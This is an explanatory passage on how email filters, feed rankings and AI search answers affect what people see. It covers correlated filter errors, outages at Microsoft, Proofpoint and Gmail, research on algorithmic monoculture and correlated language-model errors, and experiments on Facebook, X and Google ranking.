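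On these figures, hiding a wanted message is about 100 times as bad as showing a junk one, so the filter should hide a message only if it is at least about 99% likely to be junk. The cutoff should be much lower for messages that look like attempts at fraud. If one in 1,000 of those would cost a reader $10,000, showing one does an expected $10 of harm, nine times the $1.11 cost of hiding an average wanted message. The filter should then hide a message with only a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The cutoff should be higher for a message that resembles both a fraud and a real court order, because hiding a real order would cost much more than $1.11.

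## Checking whether errors cancel out or add up

Multiplying averages gives the number of important messages a filter can be expected to lose, but two filters with the same average can differ greatly in when they lose them. A filter whose errors have separate causes may lose about a thousand important messages every day, while one whose errors share a cause may lose none for years and then a million in one day.

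### How correlation changes the total

Suppose a provider handles *n* important messages a day and its filter hides each one with probability *p*. On average it hides *np* of them. The variance of the total, which measures how far it strays from that average, is:

variance = *n* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the errors are independent, each message contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so *n* messages contribute *n* · *p*(1 − *p*). The term in square brackets adjusts for shared causes. In it, *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the errors on two messages, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if knowing that the filter hid one message doesn't help predict whether it hid the other, and 1 if the filter always hides both or neither. The formula multiplies *ρ* by *n* − 1 because each message's error can be correlated with the errors on the *n* − 1 others.

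The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because its unit is messages. With a million important messages a day and an error rate of 0.1%, the filter hides 1,000 a day on average, whatever the correlation:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Average hidden per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 318 |
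| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 1 (fully shared errors) | 1,000 | 31,600 |

If the errors are independent, the filter hides between 900 and 1,100 messages on almost every day. If they are fully shared, it hides all million messages on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. Even a correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in any one pair of messages, makes the standard deviation of the daily total about 30 times as large as it is with independent errors.

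When errors are independent, good and bad luck balance out, which makes the total number of errors predictable but doesn't reduce it. The filter still hides 1,000 important messages a day, and a patient whose appointment letter is hidden isn't helped when another patient's letter is delivered.

An auditor with daily error counts can use the formula to estimate *ρ* from how much the counts vary. If the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is also 1,000, instead of the 32 expected from independent errors, *ρ* is about 0.001. The auditor must first allow for changes in mail volume, which also make the counts vary. Daily counts can also miss rare faults. In the fully shared case, there is a 69% chance that a year's records contain no errors. The auditor should therefore also check which rules, lists and models many decisions depend on.

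### Who loses the messages

Suppose the million messages come from 1,000 clinics that each send 1,000 appointment letters. If errors are random, each clinic loses about one letter a day, and loses more than five on only about one day in 1,700. Suppose instead that the filter classifies mail by the server it comes from, and hides either all of a clinic's letters or none. On average, the same number of patients miss a letter each day, but they are all patients of one clinic, which reaches nobody it wrote to.

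The average correlation in the second case is only about 0.001, because almost all pairs of letters come from different clinics. An auditor who calculated only the overall figure could miss that one sender was completely excluded. Grouping the errors by sender, server and link would make the pattern obvious.

Shared errors can also make a backup useless. If the clinic emails a reminder and the two errors are independent, the chance that the filter hides both messages is one in a million. If the filter hides both because of the clinic's server, the chance stays at one in 1,000, and the reminder doesn't help. A phone call or letter would still reach the patient.

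The same reasoning applies across providers. Suppose a newsletter has subscribers at ten providers, each with a 1% chance of blocking it. If the providers decide independently, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one blocks the newsletter, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all rely on the same blocklist, there is a 1% chance that all ten block it and a 99% chance that none does. Fewer publishers are blocked anywhere, but those that are can't reach any of their subscribers. Gmail's reliance on SURBL had a similar effect on the campaigns that shared WinRed's links.

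### Microsoft's faulty link rule

According to *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft's closing notice for a recent email failure, the company had updated one rule about web links to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing, but the rule put legitimate messages in quarantine, a holding area outside the recipient's inbox. The fault affected Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, for about seven and a half days, from 12:26 a.m. UTC on 5 February 2026 until 2 p.m. on 12 February.

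A mistake about a link affects every message that contains it, whoever sent it. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a summary of the company's preliminary report, attributes the blocking to a logic error in an anti-phishing rule, which flagged thousands of legitimate links. Users also couldn't open links in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and administrators received false warnings that someone had clicked on a malicious link. Other bugs in Microsoft's security systems then delayed the removal of the rule.

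Microsoft released the quarantined messages and unblocked the links. By the end, it expected that all the messages held because of the fault had reached their recipients. That helps someone waiting for a contract, but a patient whose appointment was on 9 February needed the message before then.

The closing notice describes the scope only as "some users" who were sending or receiving mail. While the fault was still going on, Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* noted that Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many customers or regions it affected. The summary of the preliminary report gives no total for users either, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate or estimate the harm.

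An annual error rate could also make such a fault look minor. If a rule hides 5% of an organisation's wanted mail for seven and a half days, and the filter makes no other errors that year, the annual rate is only about 0.1%, the same as in the example of the million messages.

The email security company Proofpoint made a similar mistake on 10 February 2025, when a faulty rule quarantined legitimate messages containing links (Proofpoint, 2025). When its system had repeated its corrective action on a message more than ten times, it also condemned the associated web domain, so the error could spread to other messages from or linking to that domain. Proofpoint removed the rule and said it was improving how it writes and changes rules.

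### When the provider refuses the mail

A second Microsoft fault was harder to repair because the company refused the messages instead of holding them. *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a faulty spam-rule update affected Outlook.com and Hotmail from 6 to 9 November 2026. A testing firm, DMARKOFF, sent a message to 16 mailboxes from a domain without a DMARC record, and all 16 refused it. When the firm added a basic record, all 16 accepted the same message.

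If each mailbox had decided independently, with a 50% chance of refusal, the chance of 16 refusals would have been one in 65,536. A shared rule explains the refusals much better. However, the fault came and went, so another test might have found some messages getting through.

According to Microsoft's *Announcements*, its DMARC requirement applies only to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day. But the fault also hit small offices, which had no reason to think the requirement applied to them. Microsoft removed the update, but the mail it had already refused remained undelivered. Recipients couldn't find those messages in their spam folders, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*. Senders had to spot the error notices and send the messages again.

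### Gmail's overloaded spam checks

A shared fault can also let unwanted mail through. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate from 13:02 to 17:55 UTC. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the fault to a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming mail. Gmail's software responded by retrying, which is normally sensible, but the volume of retries overloaded the spam checks and related systems for hours after the original error.

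Gmail delivered messages it hadn't scanned, with a banner telling readers to be careful. Some messages lacked the labels that sort promotional and social mail, and some arrived late, generally by up to ten minutes. Google reported no lost mail.

Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers ten minutes after the fault began. They added computing capacity, switched off some functions to reduce the load and limited retries. Google also promised longer-term changes, including better emergency controls and a way to protect the most important services when its systems are overloaded.

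Google didn't publish how many users were affected or how many messages went unscanned. At the 2022 rate of nearly 15 billion blocked messages a day, about 3 billion unwanted messages would have arrived during the fault. This is only a rough guide to how much mail was at risk, because Gmail still scanned some of it. No one knows how many people fell for a fraud because of the fault.

The two companies' systems failed in opposite ways. Microsoft's rule held back wanted mail for days, while Gmail let unscanned mail through with a warning. Gmail's choice protected the clinic's patients but exposed everyone to more junk and fraud. If Gmail had held that mail until the checks recovered, wanted messages would have been delayed by up to five hours.

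### When many institutions use the same algorithm

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many institutions use one algorithm to make the same kind of decision. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Most of the research is about hiring, so its results apply to filters only where filtering resembles hiring.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

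Suppose the algorithm correctly ranks the best candidate first but wrongly ranks the third-best second. If both firms use it, they hire the best and the third-best. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it might have hired the second-best candidate. It might also have made a worse mistake, so a separate ranking helps only if the benefit of its independence outweighs the loss of accuracy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen when rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second on the same list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better on average when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm would choose the algorithm whatever the other did, yet both would do better if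 neither used it. The problem does not arise if the algorithm is accurate enough, because both firms then hire the right people.

Spam filters don't compete in this way, because a provider can deliver a newsletter to one reader without using up anyone else's copy. The result is more relevant to news agents that look for stories. If they all use the same ranking, they will all miss the same good story, so a second agent won't correct the first one's error.

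### Being rejected everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether systems built from the same components tend to reject the same people. It measures this by systemic exclusion, the share of applicants whom every decision-maker rejects.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that such exclusion can be wrong even if the people it affects don't share a race, gender or other social characteristic. In a later manuscript, Creel adds a test for when those people have a justified complaint. They can reasonably reject the system if a practical, low-cost alternative would reduce the exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions, so that a candidate near the cutoff isn't rejected everywhere.

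Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. In their smaller example, three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of 6 cases when the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 when they use separate ones, a one-third chance either way.

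This reply depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would get more people hired if each firm hired everyone above a certain score, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. A spam filter has no such limit, because the inbox has room for every message below the spam cutoff. Separate filters can therefore give more senders at least one route to their readers. The reply is stronger for a morning briefing with room for five items, where including one message means leaving out another.

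Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole social group. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias against a group could do this, and separate algorithms would then offer some protection. But separate algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, even when none of them ranks its members last. The risk depends on the algorithms' biases as well as how many algorithms there are.

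They are more persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different opinions and tends to favor familiar candidates over those it has less data on. A new publisher with no sending history could face the same problem with a filter that relies on reputation.

Another recent paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts an upper limit on how bad the overall result can be in one kind of hiring market. The price of anarchy is the loss from everyone acting in their own interest instead of following the best joint plan. The paper finds no grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves the question open for other models. Even a small overall loss could fall entirely on a few people.

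### Language models that make the same mistakes

Users might avoid shared errors by choosing agents from different companies, if the underlying models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

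In the set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the larger set, most questions had more options, and the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

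The 60% is not the *ρ* in the formula, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas *ρ* also depends on how often two errors occur together. Their measure would be useless for filters that can only show or hide a message, because two such filters that are both wrong about a message have always made the same mistake. A tester would have to give both filters the same mail and count how often both were wrong about the same message.

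Suppose a reader uses two email agents that each miss 5% of important messages. If their errors are independent, both miss the same message only 0.25% of the time. If the second agent misses half of whatever the first one misses, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.47. The second agent still halves the number of important messages the reader misses, but an estimate that assumed independence would greatly overstate how much it helps.

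Using one model to check another can hide errors that both models make. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. Someone who audits an email agent with a similar model could get a score that is too high for the same reason, so people should mark at least some of the test messages themselves.

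Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes.

The shared model had benefits when the researchers gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

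Of the arrangements with language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, because those models were more accurate, even though their errors were more similar than those of a random selection. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current email agents.

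### Why a shared filter may still be better

A large provider sees more mail than a small one and can use the extra data to make fewer errors. Suppose a shared filter hides 0.1% of important messages, while separate filters would each hide 0.3%. Out of a million important messages a day, the shared filter hides 1,000 on average and the separate filters together hide 3,000. If every hidden message does the same harm, the shared filter is better even if all its errors occur on the same day.

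The comparison changes if losing many messages at once does disproportionate harm. A shop that loses one order in 1,000 will barely notice, but one that loses every order for a week may not be able to pay its staff. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the extra harm from concentrated losses outweighs the benefit of fewer losses overall.

Shared errors are also easier to notice. In November, one test of only 16 mailboxes found the link between missing DMARC records and Microsoft's refusals. If thousands of separate filters had each lost a few messages for different reasons, most senders would never have found a pattern. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to trace to one algorithm than to the combined effects of many.

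One company can then correct the fault for every user at the same time, but the repair may still be slow. Google's engineers fixed the Gmail fault in under five hours, while Microsoft took more than a week to finish correcting its link rule. Releasing a rule in stages would limit how many people a mistake affects before anyone notices it.

A provider can also build some variety into a shared filter. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, which could work at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether institutions could do this in practice. For example, a spam filter might hide a message only when at least two of three classifiers agree it is junk. If each classifier wrongly hides 1% of wanted messages, the combination hides about 0.03% of them when the errors are independent, but still 1% when all three make the same mistakes.

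## Measuring what ranking does to a whole population

Microsoft's engineers could tell that their link rule was faulty because it had quarantined clearly legitimate messages. A change to a feed's ranking can affect just as many people without any single decision that anyone could call a mistake. Suppose X changes one of its weights, and the newspaper's report on the school closure drops from fifth place to twelfth in 100,000 people's feeds. If 30% of them would have seen it in fifth place and only 25% see it in twelfth, 5,000 fewer people learn about the closure, but neither position was the correct one and nobody can identify which people missed the report because of the change.

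Researchers study the effects of a feed's ranking by comparing what two large, similar groups of people see, do and think when the feed is ordered differently for each group, because counting wrongly hidden items doesn't work for a feed.

### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to feeds that order posts differently. One group usually keeps the platform's normal feed, and another gets a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the ordering caused the difference.

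Researchers can measure exposure (which posts people see) and behaviour (such as time spent or accounts followed) from computer records, but they need surveys to measure attitudes. People's survey answers vary for many reasons unrelated to their feeds, so a small effect on attitudes is much harder to detect.

A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore shows the difference between two orderings, not the effect of ranking itself.

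### Early experiments

On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with the faces of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the faces, and a similar number saw no reminder. Robert Bond and colleagues checked a sample of users against public voting records and published the results in *Nature* in 2012. The reminder without faces made no measurable difference, but they estimated that the one with faces produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through recipients' friends.

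The 280,000 figure is the less certain of the two, because it depends on how the researchers identified close friends and modelled their influence on one another. A repeat of the experiment in 2012 again found more voting among recipients and their close friends. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain later warned that a platform could show such reminders only to people likely to support one side. But the reminder was an extra message, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reordering ordinary posts.

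In a study published in 2014, Facebook employees and academics tested the effect of hiding ordinary posts. They removed some emotionally positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative ones from another's, and the emotional language in users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Many people strongly criticised the fact that users hadn't known about the experiment or agreed to it. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a paper on reminders to vote, no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since.

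In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson studied search rankings in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about candidates on a mock search engine. The researchers randomly varied which candidate's favourable pages came first, and reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. That percentage is relative to the candidate's initial support. If 50 of 100 voters prefer a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only 10 people have changed their minds.

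The design of most of the experiments made a large shift likely. The American participants chose between candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew little, and gave their preferences right after a single session with no other source of news. The last experiment partly avoids this problem because its participants were Indian voters during a real campaign. But its ranking was also artificial, so it shows what a search engine could do without measuring the effect of Google's actual rankings.

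### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Meta let outside academics test its feeds around the 2020 American election on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues compared people who kept the usual feed with people who got a chronological one for three months.

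The chronological feed was less engaging. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that people with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. That is a fall of about 21%. Content changed as well:

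| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These changes are in each type of post's share of the feed, but people with the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook. If the number of posts they saw there fell in proportion, they saw about 9% fewer political posts in total, a third more posts from untrustworthy sources, and less than half as many uncivil posts.

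Despite this, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the other party). Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, points to one exception, which is that the chronological feed slightly reduced participants' knowledge of the news, by 0.035 standard deviations, in the results before the researchers weighted them to represent all American users.

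Other experiments in the same project had similar results. Cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts didn't either, although it reduced people's knowledge of the news. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues report an experiment lasting several months that cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among those who had seen the most from such sources. If these sources made up 2.6% of the participants' feeds too, the cut removed fewer than two posts in a hundred.

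In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warned that technology companies might use this finding to clear themselves of blame. The project's rules barred Meta from censoring findings and gave the academics the final say over what they published. But according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

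Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, so the "usual" feed in the comparison was partly an election-season version. The results might have been different in an ordinary year.

### Which posts Twitter's ranking favoured

Researchers can also measure what a ranking selects without changing anyone's feed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's usual feed, and the researchers obtained the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of the two sets.

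Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Readers said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17). They very slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but preferred the political posts from the chronological feed.

This is evidence that the ranking didn't simply give people what they wanted. When Milli and colleagues moved the posts people said they wanted to see to the top, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the new order removed posts from the other side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

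The participants gave their ratings immediately after reading each post, so the study can't show whether their feelings lasted. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether showing people fewer hostile posts would make them less hostile. They wrote a browser extension that reordered a person's X feed as it loaded, so they didn't need the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post with at least four of them as hostile.

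The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one trial of 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91% compared with the other participants. In another trial of 529 people, it added hostile posts to some people's feeds, which increased their exposure by 23%.

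Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate these differences with about three years of change in American attitudes. The true effects could be much smaller, though. The 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data) ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the cooling.

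People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but that difference had faded by the final survey. The final survey came right after the experiment, so it can't show how long the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted. About three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

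### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took people off a ranked feed they had often used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested moving people onto one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so being assigned the ranked feed was a change for them.

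The table shows the differences between people who switched and people with the same starting feed who didn't, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
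| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Sample size doesn't explain this, because the second column covers about 3,800 people on most measures and the first only about 1,200. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they were towards the other party.

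Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. That feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological one, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, and turning the ranking off wouldn't have removed those posts.

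People may have kept the opinions they had formed and the accounts they had started following while their feeds were ranked. This could help explain why the 2020 experiments, which tested whether removing the ranking reversed its influence, found no effect on attitudes.

However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics and got similar results, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. A better test would randomly assign people to a feed when they open their accounts.

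The results also cover only one platform in 2023. Opinion seemed to shift mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged. A ranking that promoted posts from both sides equally might not change average opinion.

### Why exposure can change without attitudes changing

A large percentage change can be a small change in what a person sees. In 2020, the chronological feed raised the share of political posts on Facebook by 15.2%, but that meant about two more posts in every hundred. People also heard about the election from television, friends and other websites.

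Changes to a feed can also offset each other. If uncivil posts and false stories both make people more hostile, a feed with fewer uncivil posts and more false stories may leave hostility about the same. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting the posts they thought would matter, which may be why they found an effect on hostility within a week.

The choice of survey question also matters. Most people already know which party they support, and few change their minds within a few months. They are more likely to be undecided about a recent event, and the changes Gauthier and colleagues found were on questions about recent events.

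Finally, a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean the effect is zero. Eckles notes that the first 2020 papers had standard errors of at least 0.01 standard deviations for survey answers. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error is then at least one percentage point either way, so the experiments could easily have missed a smaller effect.

### From a small average effect to a number of people

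Suppose a change in ranking makes people 0.2 percentage points more likely to support a proposal, and it reaches 10 million people:

10,000,000 × 0.002 = 20,000 people

This is a net figure, so the change might have persuaded 20,000 people and put nobody off, or persuaded 50,000 and put off 30,000. An experiment that compares averages can't show which happened.

Detecting effects of this size requires very large experiments. If opinion is evenly divided, researchers would need about 980,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. With 23,000 people split evenly between two groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more, or 180,000 people in 10 million. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would make the estimate more precise, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

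Multiplying an effect by a population also multiplies its uncertainty. On the investigations into Trump, Gauthier and colleagues estimated a difference of 5.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2. Among 10 million people like those they studied, that would be 550,000, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 80,000 to about a million.

The figure of 20,000 also assumes that the 10 million would react like the people in the experiment. The effect must last until people act on it. If half of it wears off each week and the vote on the proposal is three weeks away, only 2,500 of the 20,000 remain by the vote. But the effect may last or grow if the ranking keeps showing people similar posts.

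Information from other sources can shrink the effect of ranking. Field experiments partly reflect this, because participants keep watching television and talking to friends. Laboratory experiments, including most of Epstein and Robertson's, don't, so multiplying their results by the number of voters in a country would probably give far too high a total.

Opponents of the proposal who noticed the shift could also buy more advertising, which they wouldn't do over an experiment on a few thousand people. A rival platform's ranking may also favour the other side. If six million of the 10 million used that platform and its effect per user was equally strong, it would cancel 12,000 of the 20,000 and leave 8,000. If both platforms favoured the same side, the total would rise to 32,000.

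### What short experiments miss

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, writers adapt. If angry posts get more readers, people may write more of them, which will then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison leaves out this effect, because both feeds drew on posts written for a platform that already rewarded anger. An experiment that changes a few thousand readers' feeds gives writers almost no reason to change what they write.

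Participants' friends can also blur the comparison. In the 2020 experiments, people with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had shared after finding them in ranked feeds. Iyer lists this as one possible reason the experiments found no effects on attitudes. Researchers could reduce the problem by changing the feed for everyone in some towns and no one in others, but they would need many towns, because local events also affect people's opinions.

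Three months may be too short to reveal the effect of years of use. The people most affected may also be missing, because someone who distrusts researchers is unlikely to install their browser extension.

Experiments in which people stop using a platform test something broader than ranking. Before the 2020 election, the Meta project paid some people to deactivate Facebook for six weeks. Gauthier and colleagues note that this reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown how much of the effect was due to ranking, because those people also lost their friends' posts and their groups.

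### AI answers above the search results

Website visits are much easier to measure than opinions, and experiments have found large effects on visits. Google often puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary search results. The results keep their order, but they start further down the page and the reader may no longer need them.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect on 1,065 American desktop users in January and February 2026. A browser extension removed the AI answers for some randomly chosen users for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

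Google produced an AI answer for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the answer clicked through to an outside website 0.38 times per search on average, compared with 0.61 times for people for whom the extension hid it. People clicked through to no outside website in 72% of searches with the answer and 54% without it. When Google produced no answer, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the answers caused the difference.

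The effect of hiding the answer seemed to depend heavily on its position. When the answer was at the top, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search if it was shown and 0.60 if it was hidden. When it was lower down, hiding it made no difference. But Agarwal and Sen didn't vary the position themselves, and Google may put answers lower for searches where people would click anyway.

These figures imply that, with AI answers, 100 searches of all kinds lead to about 53 visits to outside websites, roughly 15% fewer than the 62 without them. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported a fall in visits of 39.8% for searches that show an AI answer, slightly more than in their first draft. They also found that links inside the answers accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

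People whose AI answers were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches as people who saw them. Readers who skip a click may lose nothing, since they may already have found the answer, but the AI answers had no measurable benefit to set against the lost visits.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how Google's AI answers affected visits to Wikipedia. Google added these answers to ordinary searches in the United States in May 2024, and later in Germany and France. They compared the change in search visits to about 500,000 English articles with the change for the same articles in German, and did the same with French. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier estimate of about 15% still circulates, for example in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*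 (2026).

The decline is probably smaller than in the browser experiment because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and Google shows AI answers for only some searches. The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one, because anything else that reduced English speakers' use of Wikipedia from May 2024 would look like an effect of AI answers.

AI answers may redirect some attention as well as reduce total visits, so some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and more people commenting in Reddit communities after AI answers appeared. Google's AI answers often cite Reddit, although Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of the ordinary results.

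Neither study could measure what happens if sites that lose readers stop producing the articles the AI answers depend on. Two weeks of browsing is too short for that, and a browser extension that hides the answers for a few hundred people doesn't change any publisher's income. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a trade survey in which the typical large publisher got 10% fewer visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that drop AI answers caused.

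## Judging when influence amounts to control

A filter's influence amounts to control only if someone can steer the filter. A filter can have a large total effect that nobody chose, because of a mistake or because many people respond to the same incentives. Google's AI answers reduce visits to other websites, for example, but this alone doesn't show that Google controls what people read.

### Accident, drift and steering

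Microsoft's faulty link rule accidentally kept wanted messages from their recipients for a week, and Microsoft removed the rule. Accidents like this rarely add up to a lasting bias, because the next faulty rule will probably affect different senders.

Influence that nobody directs can push people in the same direction for years, as when a feed that rewards angry posts leads people to write more of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour "emergent" when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts separately. An engineer who studied only the ranking code could miss this effect of the feed, because it also depends on how writers respond.

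Someone steers a filter when they choose how it should change what people see and can make that change happen. X would be steering if it gave replies less weight in order to show people fewer arguments, and people then saw fewer. Influence that nobody chose can also become steering. Once a company knows that its ranking favours angry posts and could easily change this, keeping the ranking is a decision.

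### Testing five conditions for control

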